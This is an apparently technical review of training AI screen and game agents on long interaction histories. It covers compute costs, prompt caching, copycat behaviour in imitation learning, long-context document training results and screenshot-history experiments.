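The samples with full-size screenshots contain 3.5 times as many tokens as the long sequence but take only about 1.5 times the compute, because each token attends to far fewer earlier tokens. With the older screenshots shrunk, the samples take slightly less compute than the long sequence, or nearly the same amount if the vision component is included. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to train on whole trajectories, at least at this length. The better reason is still that later actions can draw on early screenshots.

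*HybridCUA* is a real example of per-step training with shrunken history. It expanded 5,023 trajectories into 52,227 samples and kept the 46,876 that fit within the 12,000-token limit. It reports that the average sample contains about 2.7 screenshots but only 2,895 image tokens, 1.4 times as many as the current screenshot alone.

The median trajectory there has 7 steps. At full size, its screenshots would take 14,280 tokens, a small part of a 128K window. The length limit also removed a tenth of the samples. Many of these probably came from late in long trajectories, where the accumulated text is longest, and such steps could teach an agent to use something it saw long ago.

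### Prompt caching and rewritten history

Each step an agent takes adds a screenshot and some text to the end of its context. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it, so they remain valid as the context grows. Prompt caching stores them for reuse in the next call. Over the 40 steps of the example, an agent that keeps its full history would process about 2.35 million tokens without caching and 114,760 with it.

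The model can reuse stored keys and values only while the earlier text and images stay exactly the same. If the agent replaces an old screenshot with a text marker, the stored keys and values of every later token still reflect the deleted image, because each layer mixed information from that image into the tokens after it. The model then has to reprocess everything after the change.

How much compute this takes depends on where the change is. In the 40-step example, deleting only the first screenshot would force the model to reprocess about 112,000 tokens, which takes roughly 24 times the compute of an ordinary cached step. An agent that keeps only its last three screenshots changes the sequence much nearer the end. It reprocesses about 8,700 tokens at each step instead of 2,869, but it has so little history to attend to that step 40 takes about as much compute as it would with a full cached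 history. Folding old screenshots in blocks makes such changes less frequent.

A long history still occupies memory when cached, and the model has to read the cache for every token it writes. *You don't need long context* (2026) isolates this overhead by processing a shared beginning once, caching it, and then timing the generation of 1,024 tokens at different context lengths. Holding the weights and a cache of maximum length required eight H100 GPUs for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

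### Time spent outside the model

Operation counts assume that the GPUs are never idle. In practice, Xu and colleagues found that their 70B model progressed about 30% more slowly than its measured speed, because of job startup, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. Long documents were also scarce. At the 128K stage, only 34% of their image data came from such documents, and they used shorter ones for the rest.

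For an agent that learns from its own attempts, the calculation's largest omission is the time spent waiting for the software it operates. *HybridCUA*'s reinforcement-learning settings list 60 seconds for resetting the environment and half a second of waiting after each action. Training on the 40-step trajectory above would take one GPU about 58 seconds at 220 trillion operations per second. The reset alone takes about as long, and the waits after each action add another 20 seconds. Loading web pages and generating the agent's thoughts take additional time, which can only be determined by measuring rollouts.

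Developers can run many environments in parallel to keep the GPUs busy. *HybridCUA* also used separate GPUs for generating rollouts (8) and training the model (16), but the model then changes while a rollout is still in progress. *HybridCUA* discards any group of rollouts whose oldest step comes from a version more than two updates behind the current one, so a trajectory that takes longer is more likely to be out of date before the model can learn from it.

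## Why imitation learning on long histories can teach repetition

Training on long histories is expensive and can also make an agent worse. The risk arises in imitation learning, where a model learns to predict what a person did next in a recording. Both continued pretraining on recorded play and supervised fine-tuning work this way. If people usually do the same thing twice in a row, a model can predict well by repeating the previous action without using the screen.

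### The driver that never leaves the traffic light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly, but the light is an effect of braking, so on the road the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Causal confusion is this reliance on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it.

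De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, imitators given this number predicted unseen expert moves better than those without it, but scored lower when they played. They also cite a driving experiment in the game GTA V, where a model given the car's past path predicted recorded driving better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the model without the history.

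A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified the previous action as the usual cause and called the result the copycat problem. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for the first 60 and accelerates for the other 40. A model that always repeats the previous action gets 98 of the 99 predictions after the first frame right. Its only mistake is at frame 61, when the light turns green. The mistake doesn't carry over to frame 62, because the previous action in the recording is the human driver's. When the model drives, the previous action is its own, so a car that starts by braking never moves. Testing on other recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because copying also predicts those actions well.

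According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover past actions from its history. Screen agents usually meet the second condition because their earlier actions are in the context as text. Deleting that text may not help, since the model can often infer an action from the frames before and after it.

The researchers also devised a test for copying. They trained a small network to predict the next action from only the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the imitator's. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The test requires only a log of actions, so developers of screen agents could run it on their own systems.

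In their next paper, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) say that, as a rough rule, training favours the copycat if the share of steps where the action changes is smaller than the training error of the policy that would perform best in practice. In *Game-TARS*, over 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before, so a copycat is wrong on fewer than 10% of steps. To do better, a model that reads the screen would have to predict the exact key or mouse movement on more than 90% of steps. Even a good player would find that difficult, because two people rarely turn a corner at exactly the same moment.

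Desktop recordings probably teach less repetition, because merging low-level events into single commands, as in OPENCUA, removes most of the immediate repeats. Game agents that act many times a second don't get this benefit.

### Halving the weight of each repeat

ByteDance's remedy changes the loss. As *Game-TARS* explains, the k-th identical action in a row has a weight of (1/2)^(k−1). If a player holds W for five steps, the five actions have these weights:

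1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 1.94

With an ordinary loss, the weights of five identical actions add up to 5. If the player then presses the space bar, that change has a weight of 1, which is 17% of the total for the six steps. A loss that gives repeated actions less weight raises the share to 34%. Under that loss, the weights of a run of identical actions can never add up to more than 2, however long the run lasts. An earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, dealt with idle steps by deleting them from the recordings, but ByteDance rejected this because waiting is sometimes the right move.

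ByteDance compared models trained with and without the decaying loss, both on recorded play and in Minecraft. The recordings contained 1,000 trajectories with more than 100,000 steps.

| | Ordinary loss | Decaying loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all recorded steps | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy on non-repeated actions | 12% | 39% |
| Success in combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menu tasks | 37.8% | 42.3% |
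| Success in embodied tasks | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Average steps in combat tasks | 305 | 247 |
| Average steps in menu tasks | 244 | 164 |
| Average steps in embodied tasks | 168 | 172 |

The combat result is the most convincing, because success rose by half and runs got shorter. The gain of about one point in embodied tasks could easily be due to chance, and *Game-TARS* gives no error margins for any of these figures.

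### Why the better agent scores lower on plain accuracy

Overall accuracy is an average over all steps, so it mostly measures performance on repeats. ByteDance doesn't give the share of repeats in the test recordings. If it was 90%, as in the training data, the published figures imply that accuracy on repeated actions fell from 64% to 48%. If it was 60%, accuracy on them fell from 90% to 52%. In both cases the loss on the many repeats outweighs the gain on the few changes. (The definition of non-repeated accuracy in *Game-TARS* is ambiguous. This calculation assumes that it covers the steps where the player's action changed.)

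The lower share seems more plausible. A rule that always repeats the last action would score 90% on the first kind of test, far above either model. On the second kind it would score 60%, almost the same as the model trained with the ordinary loss.

Some of the drop in accuracy follows directly from the weights. Suppose a player has held W for five steps, nothing on the screen indicates when the player will stop, and players continue 90% of the time in this position. An ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives W a probability of 90%. Under the decaying loss, a sixth W counts only 1/32 as much as a change, so the best probability for W drops to 22% and the model learns to expect a change much too early. The weights hardly matter when the screen makes the right action obvious.

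This drawback may be acceptable in a game. Letting go of W a moment too soon does little harm if the agent presses it again at the next step, whereas a missed dodge can end the fight.

Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a driving simulator four years before ByteDance. Their method trains a small network to predict each action from earlier actions only, then trains the driving model with more weight on the frames where that network fails. On the standard benchmark, the reweighted model had a slightly higher error on recorded driving than an ordinary imitator with the same history, but it completed 43% of test drives, compared with 33% for the imitator. A model that saw only the current frame also completed about 43%, so reweighting removed the harm from history without making it useful. History helped only when it contained information that the current observation lacked. The benchmark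 normally includes the car's speed in the model's input, and when the researchers withheld it, the single-frame model completed 9% of drives, the ordinary history model 26%, and the reweighted model 37%.

Weights that were too steep sometimes kept the car from staying in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warned that reweighting could amplify mistakes in the recordings, because a random error looks like a change of action. An accidental key press in a game recording would also get full weight.

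### More data and larger models

Copying also becomes less of a problem with scale. The closest evidence for screen agents comes from *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). Yue, Salia and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, using up to about 7,000 hours of human play recorded at 20 frames per second.

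To measure reliance on the screen, researchers replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the recorded actions unchanged. A model that mostly copies earlier actions should hardly change its predictions. Predictions changed more for larger models and for models trained on more data, except with the smallest dataset. This shows that the larger models were more sensitive to the images, though not that they used them correctly.

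Removing past actions from the input would have prevented direct copying, but Yue and colleagues kept them because the agent then behaved more like a human player, including holding keys down for several frames. They also let people take over when the agent got stuck, and trained it on what those people did. These corrections teach the agent what to do after its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely show.

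### Remedies from robot learning

Robot researchers have studied long histories more directly, and they disagree about how much harm these histories do. Much of this work uses diffusion policies, controllers that start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that these policies' actions depend on earlier ones less than a human demonstrator's do, whereas older controllers that predict a single best movement copied earlier actions too much. As a remedy, they trained diffusion policies to predict past actions along with future ones, which on average tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

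*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with one that keeps only key frames. In the key-frame method, a vision-language model checks the camera about once a second for important events, such as a drawer opening, and the robot's policy receives the frames of those events plus the current view. The table shows success rates on real robots.

| Task | Full history | Current view only | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
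| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking puzzle | 21.0% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 5.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Scooping marshmallows | 25.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Searching drawers | 0.0% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Mark and colleagues attribute the weak results with full history to the demonstrations' limited coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, so demonstrations include only a tiny part of what a robot may encounter after a failed grasp. In simulation, they explicitly trained a policy to track how many buttons it had pressed, which the task required. Its tracking improved on human demonstrations but worsened on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, however, a policy given the full history did as well as one given key frames.

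Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the harm from long histories. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often worked well with a suitable architecture and enough data. When policies with long histories failed, they usually failed at handling the object and rarely forgot where to put it. Varying the history length during training helped when there was little data.

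The two groups also disagree about whether to freeze the image encoder. Mark and colleagues found that freezing it after training on short histories hurt performance considerably, while Agarwal and colleagues found that it often helped. The disagreement matters for Game-TARS, which freezes its vision component in the same stage that introduces 128,000-token sequences.

Not all of these remedies suit screen agents equally well:

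- Reweighting changes only the loss, and ByteDance has already shown that it works in a game. It could backfire in desktop tasks that require real repetition, such as archiving 300 messages.
- Past-token prediction is a poor fit for agents whose past actions are already in the context, because the model could just copy the text. The nearest equivalent is an exercise in *Game-TARS* that shows the model the next frame too and asks which action led to it.
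- Key frames fit well in principle, since a screen agent can store the screenshot in which a price or code appeared. But something has to recognise its importance at the time.
- Varying the history length happens automatically when a model trains on whole trajectories, because early actions have a short history and late ones a long history. However, short histories then occur only at the start of a task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues cut them from anywhere in a recording.

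*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that each form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and that no one has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

### What could change between 32K and 128K

Extending the training window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens doesn't make the simplest kind of copying easier to learn, because it needs only the previous action, which is in the context at both lengths. The longer window could still reward copying more often if longer recordings contain a larger share of repeated actions. *Game-TARS* reports that the imbalance toward repeated actions grows with trajectory length, but gives no figures for different lengths.

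A longer window offers other misleading cues, such as elapsed time. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a robot policy built on a vision-language model, with a memory of 32 frames spread evenly over the episode. The robot had to move a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses, during which nothing changed, cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, mostly because it pressed the button too early. When the researchers kept the pauses out of its memory, performance recovered.

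Removing the time stamps didn't solve the problem, because frames from the pauses still took up space in memory. Training with artificial pauses didn't either. Organising the memory by events recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. A slow web page could similarly affect a screen agent by filling its history with identical screenshots, but Zhang and An tested only robots.

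An agent may also perform worse when its history is a different length in use than in training. In *WorldToken* (2026), cutting a robot policy's history from ten steps to one or two after training lowered the success rate of all 50 policies tested. Training policies with short histories from the start recovered much of the loss. Game-TARS trains on sequences up to four times as long as the context window it uses during play, but its store of old thoughts may make up for some of the difference.

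ByteDance describes the decaying loss as part of pretraining, where sequences stop at 32,000 tokens, and does not report comparing its effects at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A comparison would train models on the same recordings at both lengths, with and without the decaying loss. Their accuracy on steps where the action changes would show whether the longer window encourages copying. The models would also need to play the game to test whether any copying hurts their performance.

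## Controlled experiments on extending a vision-language model from 32K to 128K

ByteDance's Seed group has run controlled experiments on long documents, though ByteDance has not published a version of Game-TARS trained on shorter sequences. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 128K tokens, varying the data but using 5 billion tokens in each run, and named the final model MMProLong. Their documents average 38 pages and about 85,000 tokens, or a little over 2,200 tokens per page. That is about four fifths as many as an OSWorld screenshot takes, and both pages and screenshots are images dense with small text.

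To quadruple the model's 32K window, the researchers raised the base of the rotary position embeddings from 1 million to 4 million, in proportion to the new length, as Moonshot did for Kimi-VL. The exact base mattered little. The average score fell by at most 1.3 points with a base of 2 million and by at most 2.1 points with a base of 8 million.

### Questions written from 8 to 15 pages

Writing good questions about a 40-page document normally means reading all of it. Wang and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

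1. A text-recognition model marks the titles and section headings, and a program picks consecutive sections that add up to 8 to 15 pages.
2. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 model receives images of only those pages and writes a question, an answer and a list of the pages that contain the evidence.
3. The researchers attach the question and answer to the full document of 32 to 50 pages, so the model in training has to find the evidence among everything else.

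A question that is clear within one section can be ambiguous in the whole document. For example, a financial report may state revenue for several departments and years, so "What is the reported revenue?" has several answers. The researchers therefore had Seed 2.0 add a location to each question, such as "on pages 20–25". This keeps the answers correct, but it often makes the search easier by narrowing down where to look. In a manual check of 100 examples, 97 were fully correct.

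The questions come in three types. Some ask for a fact from a single page, such as how long to soak the herbs in a recipe. Others require collecting facts from several pages, such as all the risk factors mentioned in a report. Reasoning questions require a calculation, comparison or count.

### What MMLongBench and MM-NIAH ask of a model

The main test comes from *MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13,331 examples at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. Its five categories are questions about documents, tests of finding hidden information, questions that need a Wikipedia passage about a pictured object, summaries, and image classification from labelled examples in the context. For the document questions, Wang, Yu and colleagues shorten documents that are too long, keeping the pages with the answer, and pad short ones with unrelated documents.

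MMProLong's document score is the average over three sets of these questions at 64K and 128K. Most of the questions need only one page, but 13%, 28% and 51% of the questions in the three sets require evidence from several pages.

The hidden-information tests used here come from MM-NIAH, a multimodal version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) joined web pages into long documents and hid sentences or pictures in them. In the retrieval task, the model might have to use a hidden sentence to report what a pirate's treasure contains, or pick out which of four cartoons appears inside one of the document's pictures. In the counting task, it lists the numbers given in several hidden statements, or counts the cartoons in each picture. In the reasoning task, it combines hidden statements or solves a visual puzzle. The original documents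 had up to 72,000 tokens, and MMLongBench extends them to 128K.

MMLongBench tested 46 models and found that results in one category only weakly predicted overall long-context ability. MMProLong nevertheless chose its training data by results on document questions alone. It later tested on MM-NIAH too, but reported no results for classification from labelled examples. That category is the closest to what Game-TARS does when it works out mouse sensitivity, because both require inferring a rule from many earlier images.

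### Questions against transcription

The researchers first compared five kinds of training data, with 5 billion tokens of each. Besides the three types of question, they had the model transcribe either the whole document or one to three selected pages.

| Training data | Document score |
| --- | --- |
| None (original Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50.59 |
| Questions about a single page | 55.69 |
| Questions about several pages | 56.90 |
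| Reasoning questions | 56.47 |
| Transcribing the whole document | 33.17 |
| Transcribing one to three pages | 43.80 |
| Whole-document transcription, then short instruction data | 53.84 |
| Selected-page transcription, then short instruction data | 52.44 |

Training on transcription made the answers much worse, even though the task forces a model to read dense text across the whole input. Part of the damage was that the models partly lost the habit of answering questions. After another 5 billion tokens of ordinary short instruction data, both transcription models scored two or three points higher than the original. That gain may not come from transcription at all, because the comparison doesn't include an original model trained on the instruction data alone. Training on question data still produced higher scores with half the total training.

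The result supports training on tasks that resemble the test, which is sensible if the goal is a document assistant. But a higher document score can then come from practice at answering document questions as well as from the longer context window.

### Mixed lengths against mostly near-128K lengths

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns to handle 128K tokens best from examples close to that length. In their ordinary data, 24% of the examples had at least 100K tokens. They built a second set from longer documents, and 84% of its examples had at least 100K tokens.

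| Type of question | Mixed lengths | Mostly long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single page | 55.69 | 54.37 |
| Several pages | 56.90 | 56.76 |
| Reasoning | 56.47 | 54.79 |

The researchers conclude that a model should practise finding information at many different distances. The advantage of this variety is less clear in the scores at 128K alone, where the long set was ahead by 0.1 points for both kinds of extraction question and behind by 1.6 for reasoning. The sets also differ in more than length. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the model trained on mostly long data was trained on about a quarter fewer questions. Those documents also averaged only about 1,700 tokens per page. Still, the experiment shows that training sequences don't all need to fill the 128K limit, even when the model is tested at that length.

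Agent trajectories vary in length, and the average Game-TARS post-training sequence appears to be far shorter than 128,000 tokens. Given these results, the shorter average isn't necessarily a weakness.

### Retrieval against reasoning, and added short data

Next, the researchers mixed extraction questions with reasoning questions. The document score peaked at 57.70 with eight parts extraction to two parts reasoning, compared with 56.94 for extraction alone and 56.47 for reasoning alone. They infer that finding the relevant information is still the main bottleneck.

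The scores support this only weakly. All six mixtures scored between 55.73 and 57.70, and reasoning questions also require the model to find the relevant inputs. Small differences may also be noise. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (Veselka, 2026) evaluated one finished model three times and got 71.8, 74.4 and 75.8 on MMLongBench at 128K, although with only 20 questions per task. The 8:2 mixture is a reasonable choice, but one run per ratio can't establish that it beats 6:4.

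Training on long sequences can also make a model worse at short-context tasks. To measure this, the researchers replaced part of the long data with short examples and tested each model on six short-context benchmarks.

| Share of short data | Document score | Short-task average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50.59 | 66.47 |
| 0% | 57.70 | 65.48 |
| 20% | 55.57 | 66.53 |
| 40% | 57.01 | 66.14 |
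| 60% | 56.95 | 66.05 |
| 80% | 56.60 | 66.17 |

Training only on long documents lowered scores on short tasks by about one point. The researchers accepted this drop for MMProLong and recommend 40% short data to anyone who needs to avoid it. Kimi-VL's developers were much more cautious and used 75% short data.

The model in the last row trained on 80% short data and only about 1 billion tokens of long documents, yet it kept six of the seven points that MMProLong gained. Most of the improvement on these tests apparently needs very little long data.

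### What the finished model gained

MMProLong scored 57.70 on documents, 7.1 points above the original model. The gain was almost the same at both lengths, 7.3 points at 64K and 6.9 at 128K. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 58.31 without this training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.66.

The difference grew beyond the training window. Wang and colleagues padded the same documents to 256K and 512K tokens without further training. MMProLong scored 55.09 at 256K and 52.52 at 512K, while the original model fell to 38.12 and 19.49. Because the questions and evidence stayed the same, the test measures how well a model ignores additional irrelevant material and doesn't require it to combine facts from across 512K tokens.

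On MM-NIAH, the average rose from 20.0 to 49.4, but the individual tasks changed in different ways.

| Task | Original, 64K | MMProLong, 64K | Original, 128K | MMProLong, 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 50.0 | 74.8 | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Counting | 6.0 | 27.7 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Reasoning | 27.5 | 67.3 | 8.8 | 60.3 |
| Average | 27.8 | 56.6 | 12.2 | 42.3 |

The original model's retrieval score at 128K is lower than chance. Half of the score comes from choosing among four pictures, so a model that guessed on those questions and failed every text question would get 12.5. The original model had probably stopped answering properly so far outside its training range, and part of MMProLong's gain is that it could respond at all. That is still useful, since an agent that breaks down late in a task can't use anything it saw earlier.

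Counting at 128K got worse after the training. A model can find one fact while ignoring the rest of the input, but to count, it must find every relevant item and keep the results apart. An agent checking which of 40 invoices it has already entered is doing something closer to counting. The training doesn't always make counting worse, though. When Wang and colleagues applied the same recipe to Qwen3-VL-8B, its counting score at 128K rose from 17 to 35.

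The video results also suggest that the longer window doesn't explain all of the improvement. MMProLong beat the original model by 1.7 to 3.4 points on three video benchmarks without any video training. The researchers capped each video at 24,576 tokens, which fits in the original 32K window, so those gains must come from better use of inputs that the original could already process.

Separating the two effects would take one more run, with the same questions attached to documents cut to 32K. Wang and colleagues compared many kinds of data, but all at a maximum length of 128K. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how to train at 128K than of how much of the benefit comes from training at that length.

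### Larger models and up to 100 billion tokens

Three months before MMProLong, Veselka, of the French company LightOn, published a broader study of long documents. It covers Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), extended to 344K tokens, and Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters), whose context window stayed at 256K. The main score combines five tests of visual documents, each scaled to the best model's result.

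In Veselka's continued pretraining, which included few ordinary questions, the model filled in the text of a missing page, put shuffled pages back in order, found text near a given phrase or position, and counted items across pages. Filling in missing pages mattered most; without it, the score fell by 3.0 points. These tasks resemble the transcription that hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Veselka may have avoided the same damage through model merging, which adds a fraction of the change in weights to a model that already follows instructions well. Without merging, long training degraded the models.

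The two studies appear to disagree about how much training is worthwhile. Veselka's Mistral model scored 83.5 after continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens, 83.4 after 10 billion and 84.4 after 100 billion. Supervised fine-tuning without continued pretraining reached 84.8. Wang and colleagues present continued pretraining on 5 billion tokens as an effective way to extend a model.

They argue that Veselka began with models that already had long context windows. Mistral's instruction-tuned model could process 128K tokens and Qwen3-VL could process 256K, and most of the tests were shorter than 128K. In their view, Veselka's training mainly adapted an existing ability to new tasks, while MMProLong's training had to create that ability.

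MMProLong's own results partly support this explanation. On the two document sets used for both models, the recipe added 7.9 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 1.9 to Qwen3-VL-8B, which already had a 256K window. On MM-NIAH, however, Qwen3-VL-8B still gained 11.7 points, so a long window doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well.

The two studies also disagree less about token budgets than they appear to. Wang and colleagues describe Veselka's model as better after 1 billion tokens than after 10 billion, but the difference is 0.1 points, within the noise that Veselka measured. They didn't vary their own total budget, and their run with 80% short data suggests that 1 billion tokens of long documents give their model much of the benefit too. More training helped more clearly with text in Veselka's study, where the score on HELMET, a set of long text tasks, rose from 40.4 to 46.0 and then 51.7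 as the budget grew.

Both studies found that longer examples are not always better. Veselka trained in two stages, a short one with up to 104 pages per example and a long one with up to 336. Skipping the long stage improved the main score by 1.4 to 3.0 points in three comparisons. Part of the loss came from training on the longest documents last. The Mistral model scored 81.5 with the two stages in order, 82.8 with all the examples shuffled together, and 84.6 with the short stage alone. Giving long documents more weight in continued pretraining also lowered the main score, by 1.3 points. Few of the tests were long enough to measure any benefit the long stage might have had at 300K tokens.

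An earlier text-only study, ProLong, found that training on sequences longer than those in the test does help. Veselka points out that half the documents in ProLong's 512K-token stage had fewer than 484 tokens, whereas half of those in the long stage here had at least 156 images. A stage's maximum length is therefore a poor guide to the document lengths the model trained on.

One of Veselka's simplest changes was to write "Page 1:", "Page 2:" and so on before the images. With these labels in both training and testing, the main score rose from 81.2 to 84.0. Adding them only at test time didn't help. An agent's developer could number screenshots the same way, but Zhang and An's robot shows the risk that a policy can use elapsed time instead of checking what has happened.

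### AgentFounder: whole trajectories against truncated ones

None of these document models had to take actions. The nearest comparison on agent tasks is *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its agent, AgentFounder, answers hard questions by searching the web, reading pages as text and running code. The Alibaba team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32K, then on 100 billion in sequences of up to 128K, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

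The researchers built the long training sequences from old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a language model proposed several alternative thoughts and actions. The researchers listed these with the original action, then added which one the agent chose and the real result. At the end, they marked the whole attempt as correct or incorrect. Each sequence therefore contains options, choices and their consequences, so training on it is closer to planning than answering a question about a page.

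Su and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for the ablation. They trained one model in a single 32K stage, which cut off longer trajectories. The other model also had a 128K stage with complete trajectories. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on the first attempt after the same fine-tuning. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find facts that take persistent searching, and GAIA tests general assistants.

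| Benchmark | 32K only, some trajectories cut off | 32K, then 128K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp, English | 31.4% | 35.5% |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| GAIA, text questions | 69.9% | 72.8% |

The model trained with the longer stage did better on all three results, but the model without it also had less to learn from. Truncating a trajectory removes its last steps and the verdict, so that model was trained on fewer examples of the endings of long searches. Splitting the trajectories into pieces would have kept those steps. The order of the data also differed between the two models. Su and colleagues couldn't afford to train a model at 128K throughout.

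The gains may also be partly noise. GAIA's text subset has 103 questions, so 2.9 points is three questions. When a different ablation lowered the GAIA score by the same 2.9 points, Su and colleagues attributed it to normal fluctuation. A single-stage model in that ablation was trained on about 50 billion tokens of the same two kinds of data. It scored 40.1% on the Chinese questions, more than the agent with the 128K stage, though the data may have been mixed in different proportions.

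In larger runs, the 128K stage raised the average success rate within three attempts by 1.8 points at 65 billion tokens and by 1.0 at 315 billion. Here the comparison models had trained on only 50 billion and 210 billion tokens, so the extra data could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Later text agents

Training at 32K and then 128K has become common for research agents, and the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the same progression. In another before-and-after comparison, *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that its 128K stage raised the BrowseComp score from 36.97% to 40.44%, but that stage also introduced real tool feedback and long trajectories, so the effect of length remains unclear.

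*TrajLong* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of data. It trained a text model on either raw trajectories or long-context tasks made from trajectories, with equal token budgets. Training on the constructed tasks gave higher scores on all seven benchmarks, which covered both long inputs and agents, even when the raw trajectories had a loss mask. As in MMProLong's comparison of questions and transcription, the model learned more when the task required specific information from the long input than when it only had to reproduce a sequence.

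Training on long agent traces can also extend a text model's context window. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with an 8K window on 100 billion tokens of agent-oriented data at 256K. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, the model came within about five points of a conventionally extended one at lengths up to 128K, but was 14 points behind at 256K. Including tool responses in the loss lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by about 10 points, which is direct evidence for masking those responses.

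There is also some evidence that practice at reading long inputs carries over to agents. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a small search agent with reinforcement learning on long-context reading problems. After 50 training steps, its BrowseComp score had risen by 7.0 points and its success rate on GAIA within three attempts by 4.8 points. These tasks often require the agent to process long retrieved documents, so better retrieval may explain the gains.

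### From finding a fact to choosing an action

Together, the document experiments are good evidence that training at 128K can improve retrieval from long visual inputs. The training doesn't need a huge budget, and not every sequence has to be close to the limit. A screen agent could benefit directly when it has to enter a price it saw 30 screenshots earlier, because most of the difficulty is in finding that price.

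But document questions, like needle tests, specify what to find and have fixed answers. An agent's inputs change as it works, so it may have to discard an outdated price as well as find the current one. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tests text agents on interaction histories and finds that models struggle to track and update changing facts over many steps, a problem that context length alone does not explain.

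These tests measure planning less directly. MMProLong's reasoning questions involve sums and comparisons, and the model's answers don't change what it sees next. AgentFounder does act, but success on BrowseComp can come from better searching, reading or planning. Su and colleagues suggest that its higher success rate on questions with fewer tool calls reflects improved planning, but easy questions also need fewer calls. When the agent made more than 40 calls, it succeeded only 17.5% of the time. Neither AgentFounder's results nor the document scores show whether training on longer sequences would help an agent foresee the later effects of its actions, as Sokoban requires.

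## Controlled experiments on how many past screenshots an agent should see

Researchers have also tested directly how the number of recent screenshots in an agent's context affects how many tasks it completes. In most of these experiments, the first one or two past screenshots clearly help, and further ones add very little. In the main exception, Abaskohi and colleagues used a method called REVISION to delete the unchanged parts of each image and got steady gains up to at least nine screenshots.

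### Removing unchanged patches

Consecutive screenshots are often nearly identical. Ticking a checkbox changes a few patches, while the menus, taskbar and background stay the same. Abaskohi and colleagues compared consecutive screenshots in eight benchmarks and found that, on average, 45.4% of patches repeated the previous image. OSWorld had the highest share, at 56.2%.

REVISION deletes the repeated patches before they reach the language model. A small neural network compares each patch's vector with the one at the same position in the previous screenshot, then keeps or deletes the patch. The researchers trained this network using OmniParser, a program that divides a screenshot into buttons, text fields and other regions. The network takes about 22 milliseconds, whereas OmniParser would take more than half a second.

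The oldest screenshot in the window stays whole. Every later one, including the current screen, keeps only the patches that changed, along with their original position numbers. The model therefore receives only the changed parts of the current screen and has to find the rest in earlier screenshots.

Abaskohi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AgentNet demonstrations, training a separate model for each number of screenshots. These numbers include the current screenshot. Every model also received the text of all earlier thoughts and actions. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. WebTailBench has 609 web tasks, and in AgentNetBench the model predicts the next action at fixed points in recorded tasks.

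| | 3 screenshots | 5 screenshots | 9 screenshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld, full images | 32.2% | 32.3% | 29.4% |
| OSWorld, repeats removed | 30.5% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| WebTailBench, full images | 36.3% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| WebTailBench, repeats removed | 35.2% | 40.2% | 48.9% |
| AgentNetBench, full images | 72.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| AgentNetBench, repeats removed | 70.7% | 73.8% | 77.1% |

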